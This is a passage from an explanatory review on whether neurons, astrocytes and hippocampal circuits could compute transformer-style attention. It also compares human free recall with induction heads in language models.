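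Even the networks that succeed have problems. Some, including TEM, use matrices that change with each action. These matrices do not show how neurons signal velocity, so the networks cannot reproduce the entorhinal cells that respond to both a grid of positions and heading. TEM's division into modules is also built into the network. More ordinary recurrent networks do have to process a velocity signal, but in some of them band-like units do the path integration, and these networks can still track position without their grid cells. In mice, by contrast, removing a receptor from areas next to the hippocampus disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

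A trained network can thus reproduce the brain's firing patterns through a different mechanism, so TEM-t's grid-like position codes are weak evidence that brains use attention. TEM's recall can still be rewritten as linear attention, because the rewriting works for any position code.

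## Could neurons compute softmax attention?

One step of recall in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine equals attention only if attention has no softmax, and ordinary Hebbian synapses can manage that much. Softmax attention is harder to build out of cells, for four reasons:

- An exponential energy needs weights for groups of neurons of every size, whereas a typical synapse joins two cells.
- Softmax divides each item's score by a total over all the stored items, and a single synapse has no access to that total.
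- A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, often more than 100,000 of them. As Dickson, Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues point out in *Time-Local Transformer* (2025), the brain does not store word-for-word transcripts of what it hears.
- Queries and keys come from learned matrices, and all the comparisons must use the same ones. Ellwood (2024), in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, describes what goes wrong if a bundle of axons carries one key to several brain areas. Each area's synapses transform the key differently, so the areas end up comparing different keys.

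### A neuron for every memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, got rid of the many-neuron synapses by adding neurons. Their circuit has feature neurons, whose activity represents the current state, and memory neurons, one for each stored pattern. The two groups connect only to each other:

τ_f dv_i/dt = Σ_μ ξ_iμ f_μ − v_i + I_i

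τ_h dh_μ/dt = Σ_i ξ_μi g_i − h_μ

Here v_i and g_i are the current and output of feature neuron i, and h_μ and f_μ are the current and output of memory neuron μ. The synapse between them has strength ξ_μi, I_i is outside input, and each group's time constant sets how fast it responds. The synapses onto a memory neuron store one pattern, so its current settles at the dot product of that pattern with the feature neurons' outputs. If the memory neurons respond quickly and their outputs are a softmax of their currents, one time step of length τ_f gives exactly the update derived from the log-sum-exp energy.

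The feature neurons' activity is the query, their synapses onto the memory neurons are the keys, and the synapses back are the values. The earlier example with three stored patterns would need two feature neurons and three memory neurons, and the memory neurons' outputs would be the softmax weights.

Interactions among many neurons appear only when a theorist eliminates the memory neurons from the equations, which Dehghani calls a familiar move in physics. Krotov and Hopfield call a circuit biologically plausible if no synapse joins more than two neurons, but this doesn't explain how neurons would compute the softmax, which makes each memory neuron's output depend on the currents of all the others. Inhibitory neurons might provide that dependence, but the equations do not include them. The proof that the energy falls also requires the synapse from a feature neuron to a memory neuron to be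 exactly as strong as the synapse running back, which Krotov and Hopfield admit is implausible. Dropping this requirement would let keys and values differ, as they do in transformers, but the proof would no longer hold.

The circuit can store at most one memory per memory neuron. It can store more than the 1982 network because each memory neuron adds its own synapses. Krotov and Hopfield point out that the 1982 network could store only about 573 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, while an educated Japanese reader recognises 3,000 to 5,000 different characters.

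Krotov and Hopfield suggest two places for such a circuit in the hippocampus. Some CA3 pyramidal cells, perhaps the place cells, could be memory neurons and the rest feature neurons. Or CA1 cells could be the memory neurons and layer III of the entorhinal cortex could hold the features, although CA1 sends most of its output to layer V. Human CA3 has about 2.3 million pyramidal cells. Even if all of them were memory neurons, each storing one event, they would run out after 23 days at Marr's rate of 100,000 events a day. Using one cell per memory is also hard to reconcile with place cells, which take part in the maps of many different rooms.

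*Neural Learning Rules from Associative Networks Theory* (2025) raises the related objection that Krotov and Hopfield write each memory directly into its own set of synapses. In the usual reading of Hopfield networks, each synapse is a sum of small contributions from many memories, and this reading made the theory useful to biologists. The paper points to another way of avoiding many-neuron synapses, using units with more than two states. Under certain conditions, pairwise connections between such units can reproduce interactions among many on/off neurons.

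Newer circuits avoid the one-cell-per-memory limit by representing each memory with a combination of hidden neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes one such network, whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Twenty on/off neurons have about a million combinations, but memories that use the same neurons have to share parts of their content. The scaffold networks MESH and Vector-HaSH also identify each memory by a combination of active cells, but this blurs the memories' contents.

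### Storing items as they arrive

Krotov and Hopfield's circuit doesn't explain how a new pattern gets stored in the synapses of an unused memory neuron. In 2021 Danil Tyulmankov and colleagues proposed a learning rule for this, which Gershman and colleagues summarise. The network has an input layer, a hidden layer whose activity represents the attention weights, and an output layer that produces the value. A synapse from the input to a hidden unit changes only when two further signals are both on. One is global and could be a chemical such as acetylcholine or dopamine. The other is local to the hidden unit and could be a spike in its dendrites. The local signal picks out the unit that has gone unused for longest, and the current input is stored as that unit's key.

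The rule isn't Hebbian, because these signals, not the hidden unit's own firing, select the synapses that change. Tyulmankov and colleagues note that it resembles behavioural-timescale plasticity, in which a plateau potential strengthens a hippocampal cell's recently active inputs. The resemblance is only partial, because the biological window lasts for seconds and a running animal's key would therefore blend several positions. The rule also needs a process that tracks how recently each unit was used. If the hippocampus worked this way, plateau potentials should occur mostly in cells that had not stored anything for a long time.

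Dickson and colleagues take a different approach to the storage problem and give up separate copies of past items altogether. In their network, each element of a token's vector feeds a bank of neurons whose activity decays at different rates:

dF/dt = −s F + f(t)

Here f is the incoming signal, F is a neuron's activity and s is its decay rate. Fixed connections turn this bank into a second set of units, each responding most strongly to input from a certain time ago. These units resemble time cells, neurons that fire at particular moments after an event. Attention then works on this timeline instead of a list of past tokens.

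The delays are spaced logarithmically, so each doubling of the time span requires the same number of extra neurons, but the timeline is less precise further back. If a unit's response is spread over a third of its delay, a unit for 10 tokens ago mixes about three tokens, and one for 300 tokens ago mixes about a hundred. Dickson and colleagues report that the network still processes language effectively. But an induction head, which has to find the exact word that followed an earlier "Ada", would have trouble once "Ada" was far back in the text. The design also leaves the softmax and learned matrices unchanged from an ordinary transformer.

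### Overlapping circles in the cerebellum

Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) showed in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* that Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, from 1988, comes close to softmax attention even though it contains no exponential.

In Kanerva's model, every pattern, cue and neuron has an address, which is a list of ones and zeros. The distance between two addresses is the number of places where they differ. To store a pattern, the network adds its contents to every neuron within distance d of the pattern's address. To recall, it adds up the contents of all the neurons within distance d of the cue and takes a majority vote on each element. A pattern whose address is near the cue shares many neurons with it, so it gets many votes. The cue corresponds to the query in attention, the patterns' addresses to the keys, and their contents to the values.

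Suppose addresses have 64 elements, d is 5, and there is a neuron at every possible address. A pattern whose address matches the cue exactly then shares about 8.3 million neurons with it. The shared neurons fall off quickly with distance:

| Places where pattern and cue differ | Neurons they share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,303,633 |
| 2 | 1,274,786 |
| 4 | 231,076 |
| 6 | 36,022 |
| 8 | 4,102 |
| 10 | 252 |

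An exponential would divide the number by the same factor at every step. Here the factor is between about 5.5 and 9 up to a distance of 8, then rises to 16, and beyond 10 the two share nothing. Since the nearest patterns get nearly all the votes, the error at long distances has little effect. The votes divided by their total are therefore close to softmax weights if the queries and keys have the same length and β suits the radius d.

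Bricken and Pehlevan checked this against transformers that rescale their queries and keys to length 1 and learn β in training. Across five translation tasks, the heads learned values of β between 10 and 25. These fall among the values that suit a sparse distributed memory for different purposes, such as tolerating damaged cues or storing as many patterns as possible. The agreement is evidence about trained transformers. The comparison values also assume random patterns, but real keys are not random.

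The proposed biological counterpart is the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps control movement. Its many granule cells would be the neurons with addresses, and the mossy fibres would bring them the cue. Each granule cell's long axon, called a parallel fibre, contacts thousands of Purkinje cells, and those synapses would hold the stored contents. Climbing fibres would deliver the contents during storage. Purkinje cells would take the majority vote through their firing threshold. The mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly brain, has a similar layout.

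With a realistic number of neurons, the radius strongly affects how many fall within the circle around a cue. With d = 5, the circle includes only about one address in two trillion, so even a hundred billion neurons with random addresses would leave most circles empty. A radius of 15, which suits noisy cues, includes about one address in 80,000, so with a million neurons each circle would contain about a dozen. Neurons could also learn addresses close to the patterns that occur.

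Granule cells would have to fire sparsely, and inhibition would have to silence all but the most active ones. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) identifies the second requirement, which Golgi cells would have to meet, as the weakest biological point of its model. Bricken and Pehlevan add that the model does not explain how the mossy and climbing fibres synchronise, or how Purkinje cells store time intervals. The model also assumes that the addresses (keys) and contents already exist, whereas the upper layers of a transformer compute new ones from the current text.

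### Astrocytes that divide

Astrocytes are brain cells that signal mainly through changes in their calcium level instead of spikes. Their fine branches, called processes, wrap around synapses, and one human astrocyte can cover 270,000 to 2 million synapses. Because it reaches so many, an astrocyte could supply the total that softmax divides by. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) describes a circuit that does this.

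The circuit has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and it alternates between writing and reading. The hidden neurons apply a function φ, chosen so that φ(x)·φ(y) is approximately the exponential of x·y. Random connections followed by a cosine or exponential response are enough for this. As each token arrives during writing, two sets of connections change:

H → H + v φ(k)ᵀ

g → g + φ(k)

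The matrix H holds the strengths of the synapses from the hidden layer to the output layer, which learn by a Hebbian rule. The vector g holds the strengths of the signals from the hidden neurons to the astrocyte. During reading, a query q produces an output H φ(q), which is approximately the sum of the values v_i, each multiplied by exp(k_i·q). The astrocyte's calcium rises to g·φ(q), which is approximately the sum of exp(k_j·q) over all the keys. The astrocyte divides the strengths of the synapses in H by its calcium level, which completes the softmax.

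For example, if the query's dot products with two keys are 2 and 0, the neurons produce 7.4 parts of the first value and 1 part of the second. The calcium level is 8.4, so the final output is 88% of the first value and 12% of the second.

No synapse joins more than two neurons, and the circuit does not store tokens separately, because H and g stay the same size as the text grows. The learned matrices for queries, keys and values are ordinary connections, which a chemical such as acetylcholine could switch between writing and reading. Random functions get less accurate as the softmax gets sharper, which also happened in the compressed dense memories. In simulations by Kozachkov and colleagues, a hidden layer 5 to 10 times as wide as the token vectors gave outputs very similar to a transformer's. They also copied the weights from the first block of ALBERT, a small language model, and fed in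 200 words. With enough hidden neurons, the simulated calcium level followed the real softmax totals.

It is doubtful that astrocytes work fast enough. They can respond to neurons within a few hundred milliseconds, which may be fast enough for reading. Writing requires the signals from neurons to astrocytes to change strength with every token, and nobody has seen that happen in less than a second. Kozachkov and colleagues say this may be because of the limits of calcium imaging. They also describe a version without astrocytes, in which an inhibitory neuron does the dividing by letting current leak out of the dendrites. Physiologists disagree about whether this kind of inhibition divides firing rates.

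Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing the astrocyte theory by training a transformer and an animal on the same hippocampal task, then silencing the animal's hippocampal astrocytes. If hippocampal activity still resembled the transformer's as much as before, that would count against the theory. If the resemblance weakened, that would be only weak support, because astrocytes also keep synapses healthy and silencing them could disturb the activity for reasons unrelated to the theory.

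### Astrocytes that store

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, give astrocytes a different job. Here the memories are in the astrocyte itself, in how readily calcium or another molecule moves between each pair of its processes. T_ijkl is the strength of this flow between the process at the synapse joining neurons i and j and the process at the synapse joining k and l. Once the astrocyte settles, the strength of the synapse between i and j is

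g_ij = Σ_kl T_ijkl φ_k φ_l

where φ_k is now the firing rate of neuron k. The synapse between two neurons therefore depends on what other, possibly distant, neurons are doing. If T is a sum over the stored patterns of the products ξ_i ξ_j ξ_k ξ_l, the network has a fourth-power energy, and its capacity grows as N³.

The N neurons, N² synapses and N² processes come to about N² units, so each unit holds about N memories, whereas in Krotov and Hopfield's circuit the number per unit stays constant. This comparison leaves out the flows between processes. A network of 1,000 neurons would have a million processes, and storing on the order of a billion memories would take about a trillion separately adjusted flows. Krotov and Hopfield's circuit would need a billion memory neurons with 1,000 synapses each, also a trillion in total, so the astrocyte reduces the number of cells but not the number of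 adjustable connections.

Every process would also have to exchange calcium with every other process, at a rate set separately for each pair. Kozachkov and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether an astrocyte can do this. If each process has fewer connections, the capacity falls in proportion. The energy function requires flows that are equal in both directions, which is a more natural assumption here than in a Hopfield network because diffusion is equal in both directions.

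In the preprint of this work, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) stored 25 small colour photographs in a simulated network and retrieved them. They also trained a version without the symmetric connections to restore pictures with roughly 40% of their pixels hidden. Setting all the flows to 1 makes the network's stable states approximate the output of self-attention, but the flows then store nothing. The theory predicts that blocking calcium movement inside astrocytes would badly impair recall.

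### Matching spikes in a dendritic spine

Ellwood argues that models based on the hippocampus leave out two features of transformers. These models compare one query at a time with many keys, and their keys are long-term memories, whereas a transformer computes as many queries as keys and computes them all from the current input. He proposes representing each query and key as a short train of spikes. An axon sends the same spike train to every cell it contacts, however strong the synapse, so the copies of a key stay identical.

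The query is the train of spikes that a pyramidal cell fires in response to inputs near its cell body. These spikes travel back up into the cell's upper dendrites, where other axons make contact, each carrying one key. Most of those contacts are on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrite. The NMDA receptors on a spine let calcium in only if the axon has just released glutamate and the spine's voltage is raised, as it is when a spike arrives from the cell body. The calcium that enters therefore measures how well the two trains match. If K is a function that peaks when the spikes nearly coincide, then

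∫ [Ca²⁺]⁴ dt ≈ Σ_pre Σ_post K(t_post − t_pre)

This is a slightly blurred dot product. It explained 81% of the variation in the calcium signal in Ellwood's simulation of a pyramidal cell with 1,500 spines and 150 input axons. The fourth power suppresses small leaks of calcium.

If the calcium at a spine passes a threshold, the synapse becomes eight times stronger for a few seconds. The same axon then sends its value and can drive the cell by itself. Ellwood set the threshold so that, in 90% of runs, none of the 149 non-matching axons crossed it. The matching axon crossed it 45% of the time when the spike trains lasted half a second, 82% when they lasted one second and 98% when they lasted two. Random shifts of about 2 milliseconds in the spike times reduced the 82% rate to 73%.

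A fixed threshold replaces the softmax, so a query sometimes retrieves nothing and sometimes retrieves two values added together. Matching is also slow, and Ellwood expects it to fail if a cell has thousands of independent inputs. The largest gap in the proposal is the eightfold strengthening. Increases of that size occur for short periods, but neuroscientists attribute them to the sending side of the synapse, which has no information about whether the receiving cell fired in time. One experiment in a brain slice could greatly strengthen the proposal. Researchers would make one axon and one cell fire together for a second, then check whether that axon alone could drive the cell.

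### Queries and keys in the layers of the cortex

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, work at the larger scale of the hypercolumn, a small block of cortex that runs through all six layers and handles, for example, one part of the visual field. They treat the activity of its cells at any moment as a token and its wiring as a transformer block. Layer 4 receives signals from the thalamus and passes them up to layers 2 and 3 as values. Feedback from higher areas arrives in layer 1 as queries, and sideways connections in layers 2, 3 and 5 carry keys from neighbouring columns. The dendrites of pyramidal cells detect matches between queries and keys, inhibitory neurons make the matches compete, and the strongest matches control how much of the layer 4 signal gets through. Groups of cells that sample different surroundings act as attention heads.

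The source of the values is an important difference from transformer attention. In a transformer, a match with another token's key retrieves that token's value. Here the keys come from the column's neighbours but the values come from its own layer 4, so a match seems to turn the column's own input up or down. The queries also differ, because one feedback signal can reach many columns, while each token in a transformer has its own query. König and Negrello suggest that in early sensory areas, learned lateral connections could replace much of the comparison between queries and keys. That would make those areas less like a transformer, whose matches depend on the current input.

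König and Negrello present the mapping as a hypothesis and a basis for working models, and they list its predictions. A change of context should alter responses more in layers 2, 3 and 5 than in layer 4. Cells in one column should respond alike to simple stimuli but differently to rich scenes. Older theories of feedback and gain control would make similar predictions. The prediction about timing is more distinctive. The matching signal should come first, then the competition through inhibition, and then the change in the layer 4 signal.

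### What experiments have reached

None of these proposals comes with a test in tissue or in an animal. Experiments have found some of the parts that the proposals rely on:

| Proposal | How its authors tested it | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| Krotov and Hopfield: feature and memory neurons | Mathematical proof | Recurrent connections in CA3, but no sign of one cell per memory |
| Tyulmankov and colleagues: two signals that select a key's synapses | Simulation | Behavioural-timescale plasticity in CA1 and CA3 |
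| Bricken and Pehlevan: sparse distributed memory | Proof, simulation and comparison with trained transformers | Matching wiring in the cerebellum and the fly's mushroom body |
| Kozachkov and colleagues: astrocytes that divide | Simulation with a transformer's weights | Astrocytes in the hypothalamus that scale many synapses by one factor |
| Kozachkov and colleagues: astrocytes that store | Proof and simulation | Groups of astrocytes that become active in learning and again in recall |
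| Ellwood: spike matching in spines | Simulation of one detailed cell | Calcium entry that depends on the timing of both cells' spikes |
| König and Negrello: cortical columns | No simulation or experiment so far | Layered wiring of the kind the mapping uses |

The newest results concern astrocytes in memory. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a review, describes work by Williamson and colleagues, who found that astrocytes active during learning become active again during recall. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* adds that noradrenaline helps to mark these cells for later use, and takes the findings as a reason to include astrocytes in models of memory. The findings show that astrocytes take part in recall, but not that an astrocyte adds up scores and divides by the total, or that patterns of calcium flow hold the memories.

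There is no experimental evidence yet on how a brain would learn the matrices for queries, keys and values. Transformers learn them by sending error signals backwards through the network, over far more words than any person hears. Ellwood calls training a neural transformer through experience an unsolved problem, as it is for other models of neural circuits. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that training a large transformer may be closer to evolution than to one lifetime of learning. In that case, a person would be born with much of the wiring that produces queries and keys, and would need to learn only what to store with it.

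## Do brain recordings and human recall look like attention?

A brain could organise its memories as attention does, using one representation to find a memory and another to hold its content, even if it doesn't compute a softmax. Such an organisation should affect what people remember and how their neurons fire. Gershman and colleagues gathered evidence for a version in which the hippocampus and neighbouring regions hold the keys and the neocortex holds the values.

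### An index to the cortex

The hypothesis derives from hippocampal indexing theory, which Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986. Suppose you hear a piano while having lunch with a friend. Cells in different parts of the neocortex respond to the tune, the friend's face and the room. According to the theory, plasticity links these cells to a small group of hippocampal cells that is unique to this lunch but need not represent the piano or the friend. When you hear the tune again, the cortical cells that respond to it reactivate the hippocampal group, which then reactivates the other cortical cells.

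Key-value memory gives a reason for this arrangement. In a Hopfield network, a stored pattern is both the address and the content, so making two similar memories easier to tell apart also distorts them. Separate keys can be moved apart without changing the content. Gershman and colleagues showed this with a toy network that learned two-dimensional keys and values and had to return the features of the right class when given any key. Training moved the keys of two classes into opposite quadrants of the plane, while the values converged to the features.

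For example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, a query equal to the first key gives that key only 55% of the softmax weight. If learning moves the second key to (−1, 0), the first key's share rises to 88%, without changing the value stored with either key.

The cortical activity that accompanied learning reappears during recall. This reactivation depends on the hippocampus, and recall depends on the reactivation. People with semantic dementia, in whom anterior temporal and prefrontal areas degenerate, lose much of their knowledge of meanings but can still recognise recent experiences fairly well. In attention terms, they seem to have lost the values but kept the keys. These findings fit indexing theory, but they also fit the idea that the hippocampus stores a rough copy of each event and the cortex fills in the detail.

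A noisy cue could match the wrong key, so Gershman and colleagues suggest that attractor dynamics clean up the match, either in CA3 or in a loop with the entorhinal cortex like the one in Vector-HaSH.

### Memories that come back

If recall depends on finding the right key, people could forget things that their brains still store. Gershman and colleagues argue that most forgetting is of this kind. In 1970 Richard Shiffrin gave people a series of word lists and asked them to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of that list and not on the length of the one after it, so the later words had apparently not pushed the earlier ones out. In 2020 Sam Berens and colleagues tested people's memory for locations they had learned to associate with words. After longer delays people failed to recall more of the locations, but the ones they did recall were as precise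 as before.

Reminders can also restore lost detail in a memory. Gordon Winocur and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock in one place. A day later the rats froze only there, but after a week they froze in a different place too. A short return to the original place made their fear specific to that place again, though not in rats with hippocampal lesions. On the key-value account, the reminder activated the right key, and the lesion had removed the keys.

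Other accounts explain these results too. A memory with a single store also suffers interference, as crosstalk in Hopfield networks shows, and a better cue can overcome some of it. The short return may also have taught the rats something new about the original place, repairing the memory instead of helping the rats retrieve it.

Gershman and colleagues illustrate recovery with a small network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then T-shirts from trousers. After it learned the clothing, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. Each training step adds a term to a layer's weights. This term is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal, so the step stores the input as a key and the error as a value. When the team multiplied the terms from the digit training by a number greater than 1, the network could classify digits again without more training.

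The team could single out those terms only because it knew each one separately. The finished weights contain only their sum, so a brain would need cells or synapses specific to the old memory to do the same. It may have them, since neuroscientists have recovered memories in animals with experimental amnesia by using light to reactivate cells linked to the memory.

### Similar routes that grow apart

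If keys serve to tell memories apart, they should change when similar memories cause confusion. Chanales and colleagues found that as participants learned overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for the overlapping locations gradually became less alike, until they were less similar than the patterns for locations that did not overlap. Stronger repulsion between the patterns was associated with more accurate discrimination between the routes.

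The simple pattern separation that theorists attribute to the dentate gyrus would not explain this reversal. It could make the patterns for two overlapping routes as different as those for two unrelated routes, but not more different, and it should act from the start instead of building up with training. It is harder to rule out that learners come to think about different things on the two routes, such as their separate destinations. The hippocampal patterns would then differ because the content of the memories differs, without any need for a separate key.

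Gershman and colleagues predict from their hypothesis that repulsion in long-term memory should be reversible. Nobody had tested this when they wrote in 2025, but a test could help here. Experimenters could train people to distinguish two overlapping routes, then change the task so that confusing them no longer matters, and see whether the hippocampal patterns become more similar again. A reversal alone would be weak evidence, because further training can undo many kinds of learning. The evidence would be stronger if cortical activity and people's memory for the details of each route stayed the same throughout.

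### Knowing without recalling

People often sense that they know an answer before they can produce it. When people cannot answer a general-knowledge question, they can still predict, imperfectly but better than chance, whether they will recognise the answer later. Lynne Reder found that people can judge whether a trivia question is answerable faster than they can answer it. More familiar cues strengthen this feeling of knowing without improving recall. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the feeling comes from matching a query to the keys, which a person can do without retrieving a value. If so, keys guide memory even though people can never report them.

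Softmax weights alone could not produce a feeling of familiarity. Scores of 5 and 4 give weights of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of −5 and −6, even though the lower scores mean that nothing in memory matches well. A brain that judges familiarity by matching would have to use the scores before a softmax rescales them.

Separate keys may not be necessary either. Hopfield's overloaded network had a single store but could still usually distinguish familiar states from new ones. Gershman and colleagues argue, though, that most standard models cannot tell whether something is in memory without at least partly retrieving it.

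### Barcodes in food-caching birds

The most direct evidence for an index comes from black-capped chickadees, which hide seeds and remember where. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (Fang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings that Selmaan Chettih and colleagues made from the birds' hippocampus. The birds moved around a grid of identical sites, each with a perch and a small compartment behind a rubber flap. When a bird only visited a site, its place cells fired according to its location. When it hid a seed, a sparse and seemingly random set of cells also fired in strong bursts, and much the same pattern returned when the bird retrieved that seed.

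The researchers call these patterns barcodes. Each cache had its own, and neighbouring sites had unrelated barcodes even though place-cell activity there was similar. Gershman and colleagues add that the hippocampus had distinct patterns for more than 100 cache sites, and even for separate caches at the same site. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, call this key-value-like coding.

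A barcode is like a key because it identifies a memory without resembling its content. But the hippocampus also holds some of the content. Some of its activity signals the bird's location, and some signals the presence of a seed, regardless of the site. The same cells take part in barcodes and in the place code, with about as much overlap as expected by chance. These findings don't fit a clean division with keys in the hippocampus and values in the cortex.

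Fang and colleagues, who include Chettih, built a recurrent network that mixes the index and the content in this way:

d**v**/dt = −g **v** + r J **x** + **p**

**v** holds the cells' voltages, **x** their firing rates, and **p** an input that depends on location. J contains random connection strengths, g is a leak that depends on overall activity and limits it, and r switches the recurrent connections on or off. When r is 0, the cells follow **p**. When r is 1, the random connections scramble **p** chaotically, so two neighbouring sites produce quite different patterns.

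If the connections are weak, the scrambling disappears, and if they are very strong, the activity patterns at neighbouring sites lose all similarity. At intermediate strengths the activity combines a smooth place code with a barcode, as in the birds. Hebbian learning then stores the whole pattern, including an input that signals the seed, as an attractor. When the simulated bird comes back with r at 1, the place input leads the network to the stored pattern. The barcodes reduce interference between caches at nearby sites, while the place code lets the network search a wider area when the task requires it.

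This network is an autoassociative memory that stores the barcode as part of the pattern, so the recordings can be explained without separate keys and values. The recordings also do not show that chaos generates the barcodes, although a version of the network without recurrence needed an unreasonable number of cells. Barcodes also seem to be different from the repulsion between routes, since a barcode appears in a single event and looks random, while repulsion grows with practice.

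Human recordings may show something closer to a division of labour between neurons. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate groups of neurons coordinate their activity to support memory for an item in its context. However, people can report the context of a memory, and Gershman hypothesizes that they cannot report a key, so a context is not necessarily a key.

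### How people search a list

Attention may also resemble how people move from one memory to the next. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. In 2009 Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana published the context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, which explains these patterns with a mental context that drifts as people study the list.

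Let f_i be a vector that stands for word i, with a single 1 in that word's position. After each word the context c becomes

c_i = ρ c_(i−1) + b f_i

The number b sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ = √(1 − b²) keeps its length at 1. The context is thus a fading record of recent words. Hebbian learning links each word, in both directions, to the context that was present just before it. During recall, the model compares the current context c with all these study contexts, and the chance of recalling word i is

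P(i) = softmax( β c_(i−1) · c )

At the end of the list, the current context most resembles the study contexts of the last few words, so recall often starts there. Each recalled word then brings back two things, its own vector and its study context, and a parameter γ sets their proportions:

(1 − γ) f_i + γ c_(i−1)

The model adds this to the current context and searches again.

Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E, with b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8, and a person has just recalled C. Ignoring whatever remains of the earlier context, the matches are:

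| Word | Match with C's own vector | Match with C's study context | Match with an equal mix | Chance of recall at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 8% |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 12% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 53% |
| E | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 27% |

C's vector entered the context only after C appeared, so it is a stronger cue for the words that followed. C's study context is equally similar to the contexts of the words before and after it. Combining the two cues produces the pattern seen in human recall, a gradual fall-off in both directions with a preference for moving forward.

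The formula for P(i) has the form of softmax attention. The current context is the query, the study contexts are the keys and the words are the values. CMR uses the weights as probabilities to recall one word, whereas attention uses them to average all the values.

### Induction heads as recall

An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that one form of the induction-head circuit has the same structure as CMR. A head in an early layer finds the earlier copy of the current token and returns its position. A later head uses that position as a query and retrieves the token that came next. Similarly, a word in CMR retrieves its old context, and the updated context retrieves a word. CMR's Hebbian connections from words to contexts amount to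 linear attention, with past words as keys and their contexts as values. However, a transformer can assign positions to all tokens at once, while CMR has to compute its context word by word.

To see whether trained heads behave like CMR, the team gave language models a list of 100 common words in random order, then repeated the list. For each word in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the words within five places of its first appearance. In GPT-2 small, the scores of induction heads fell with distance in both directions and were higher for later words, as in human recall.

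Ji-An and colleagues then fitted CMR to every head in 12 models. For the 20 heads with the strongest induction behaviour, the average misfit was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with as many adjustable parameters. The fitted drift rates fell in a similar range to people's. Removing the 10% of heads most like CMR made most models worse at using earlier text to predict later text than removing random heads did. This does not show that the human-like pattern makes these heads useful, since they may have other properties, and other heads can compensate for missing ones.

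CMR can also fit behaviour that is not very human, such as reciting a list in strict order when b = 1 and γ = 0. The human-like curves describe the attention scores before the softmax. After the softmax, the strongest induction head in GPT-2 small puts most of its weight on the single next word.

The models' predictions also show this narrower focus. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares language models' temporal biases with principles of human memory, and *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) traces how effects of list order and nearness emerge during training. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order and then repeated a word from the middle. The team averaged the probability of every possible next word over 5,000 shuffled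 lists.

People in free recall would favour several words on both sides of the repeated one. In most of the models, only the word immediately after it was more likely than distant words. The basic version of Mistral tended to repeat the same word instead, and Llama showed almost no preference. Bajaj and colleagues compare the pattern in most models to serial recall, in which people have to reproduce a list in order.

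Removing 100 induction heads reduced the models' preference for the next word in the list. In the instruction-tuned versions, increasing the number of induction heads removed from one to 100 lowered that word's probability from 4.3% to 1.4% in Mistral and from 0.42% to 0.02% in Qwen. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. These probabilities are all small because a single repeated word is weak evidence that a list is about to start again. The models' task also differs from human free recall, in which people may use any order that helps them. Repeated text usually continues in its original order, so a good predictor should favour the next word.

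### Translation networks that recall word lists

The transformer's predecessors are closer to CMR in one respect. The translation networks for which researchers invented attention read a sentence word by word and updated a hidden state as they went, much as CMR updates its context. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, matched the two kinds of model step by step. When CMR recalls a word and brings back its study context, the average context it retrieves is

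Σ_i softmax( β c_(i−1) · c ) c_(i−1)

where c is the context that cued the recall. Attention in the translation network returns the same kind of sum, with hidden states in place of contexts. The formula is also one update of the modern Hopfield network, with the study contexts as its stored patterns. The match between CMR and attention holds only on average, though. On any one occasion CMR brings back the context of a single word, while attention returns the blend every time.

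Salvatore and Zhang fitted such a network to each of 171 people's recall of 16-word lists. On lists held back from training, it reproduced people's recall curves with less error than CMR did. But the network has far more parameters, and CMR predicted better when there was less training data.

They also trained a network without human data, rewarding it for each correct word and penalising it for errors and repetitions. Once fully trained, it almost always began with the first word and went forward in order. In CMR, this works because a word's own vector reliably pushes recall forward, while its study context pushes equally in both directions. Someone who starts at the end therefore has no reliable way back to the beginning. Only a small proportion of people, those with the best recall, follow this strategy. Most people often start near the end and sometimes move backwards. The network did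 both early in training but stopped as it improved, so average human recall is more like that of a half-trained network than a fully trained one.

Removing attention from the network allowed a comparison with amnesia. In an earlier study, ten people with damage to the medial temporal lobe recalled fewer words than 16 healthy people and moved backwards through the list less often. A network without attention also recalled fewer words when its hidden state had only 32 or 64 numbers. With 128 numbers, it did as well as the network with attention. Salvatore and Zhang compare a large hidden state to a large working memory, which could hold the list without help from the hippocampus. The network without attention never developed backward recall during training. This matches the patients better than a general loss of performance would, but the fully trained network with attention did not move backwards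 either.

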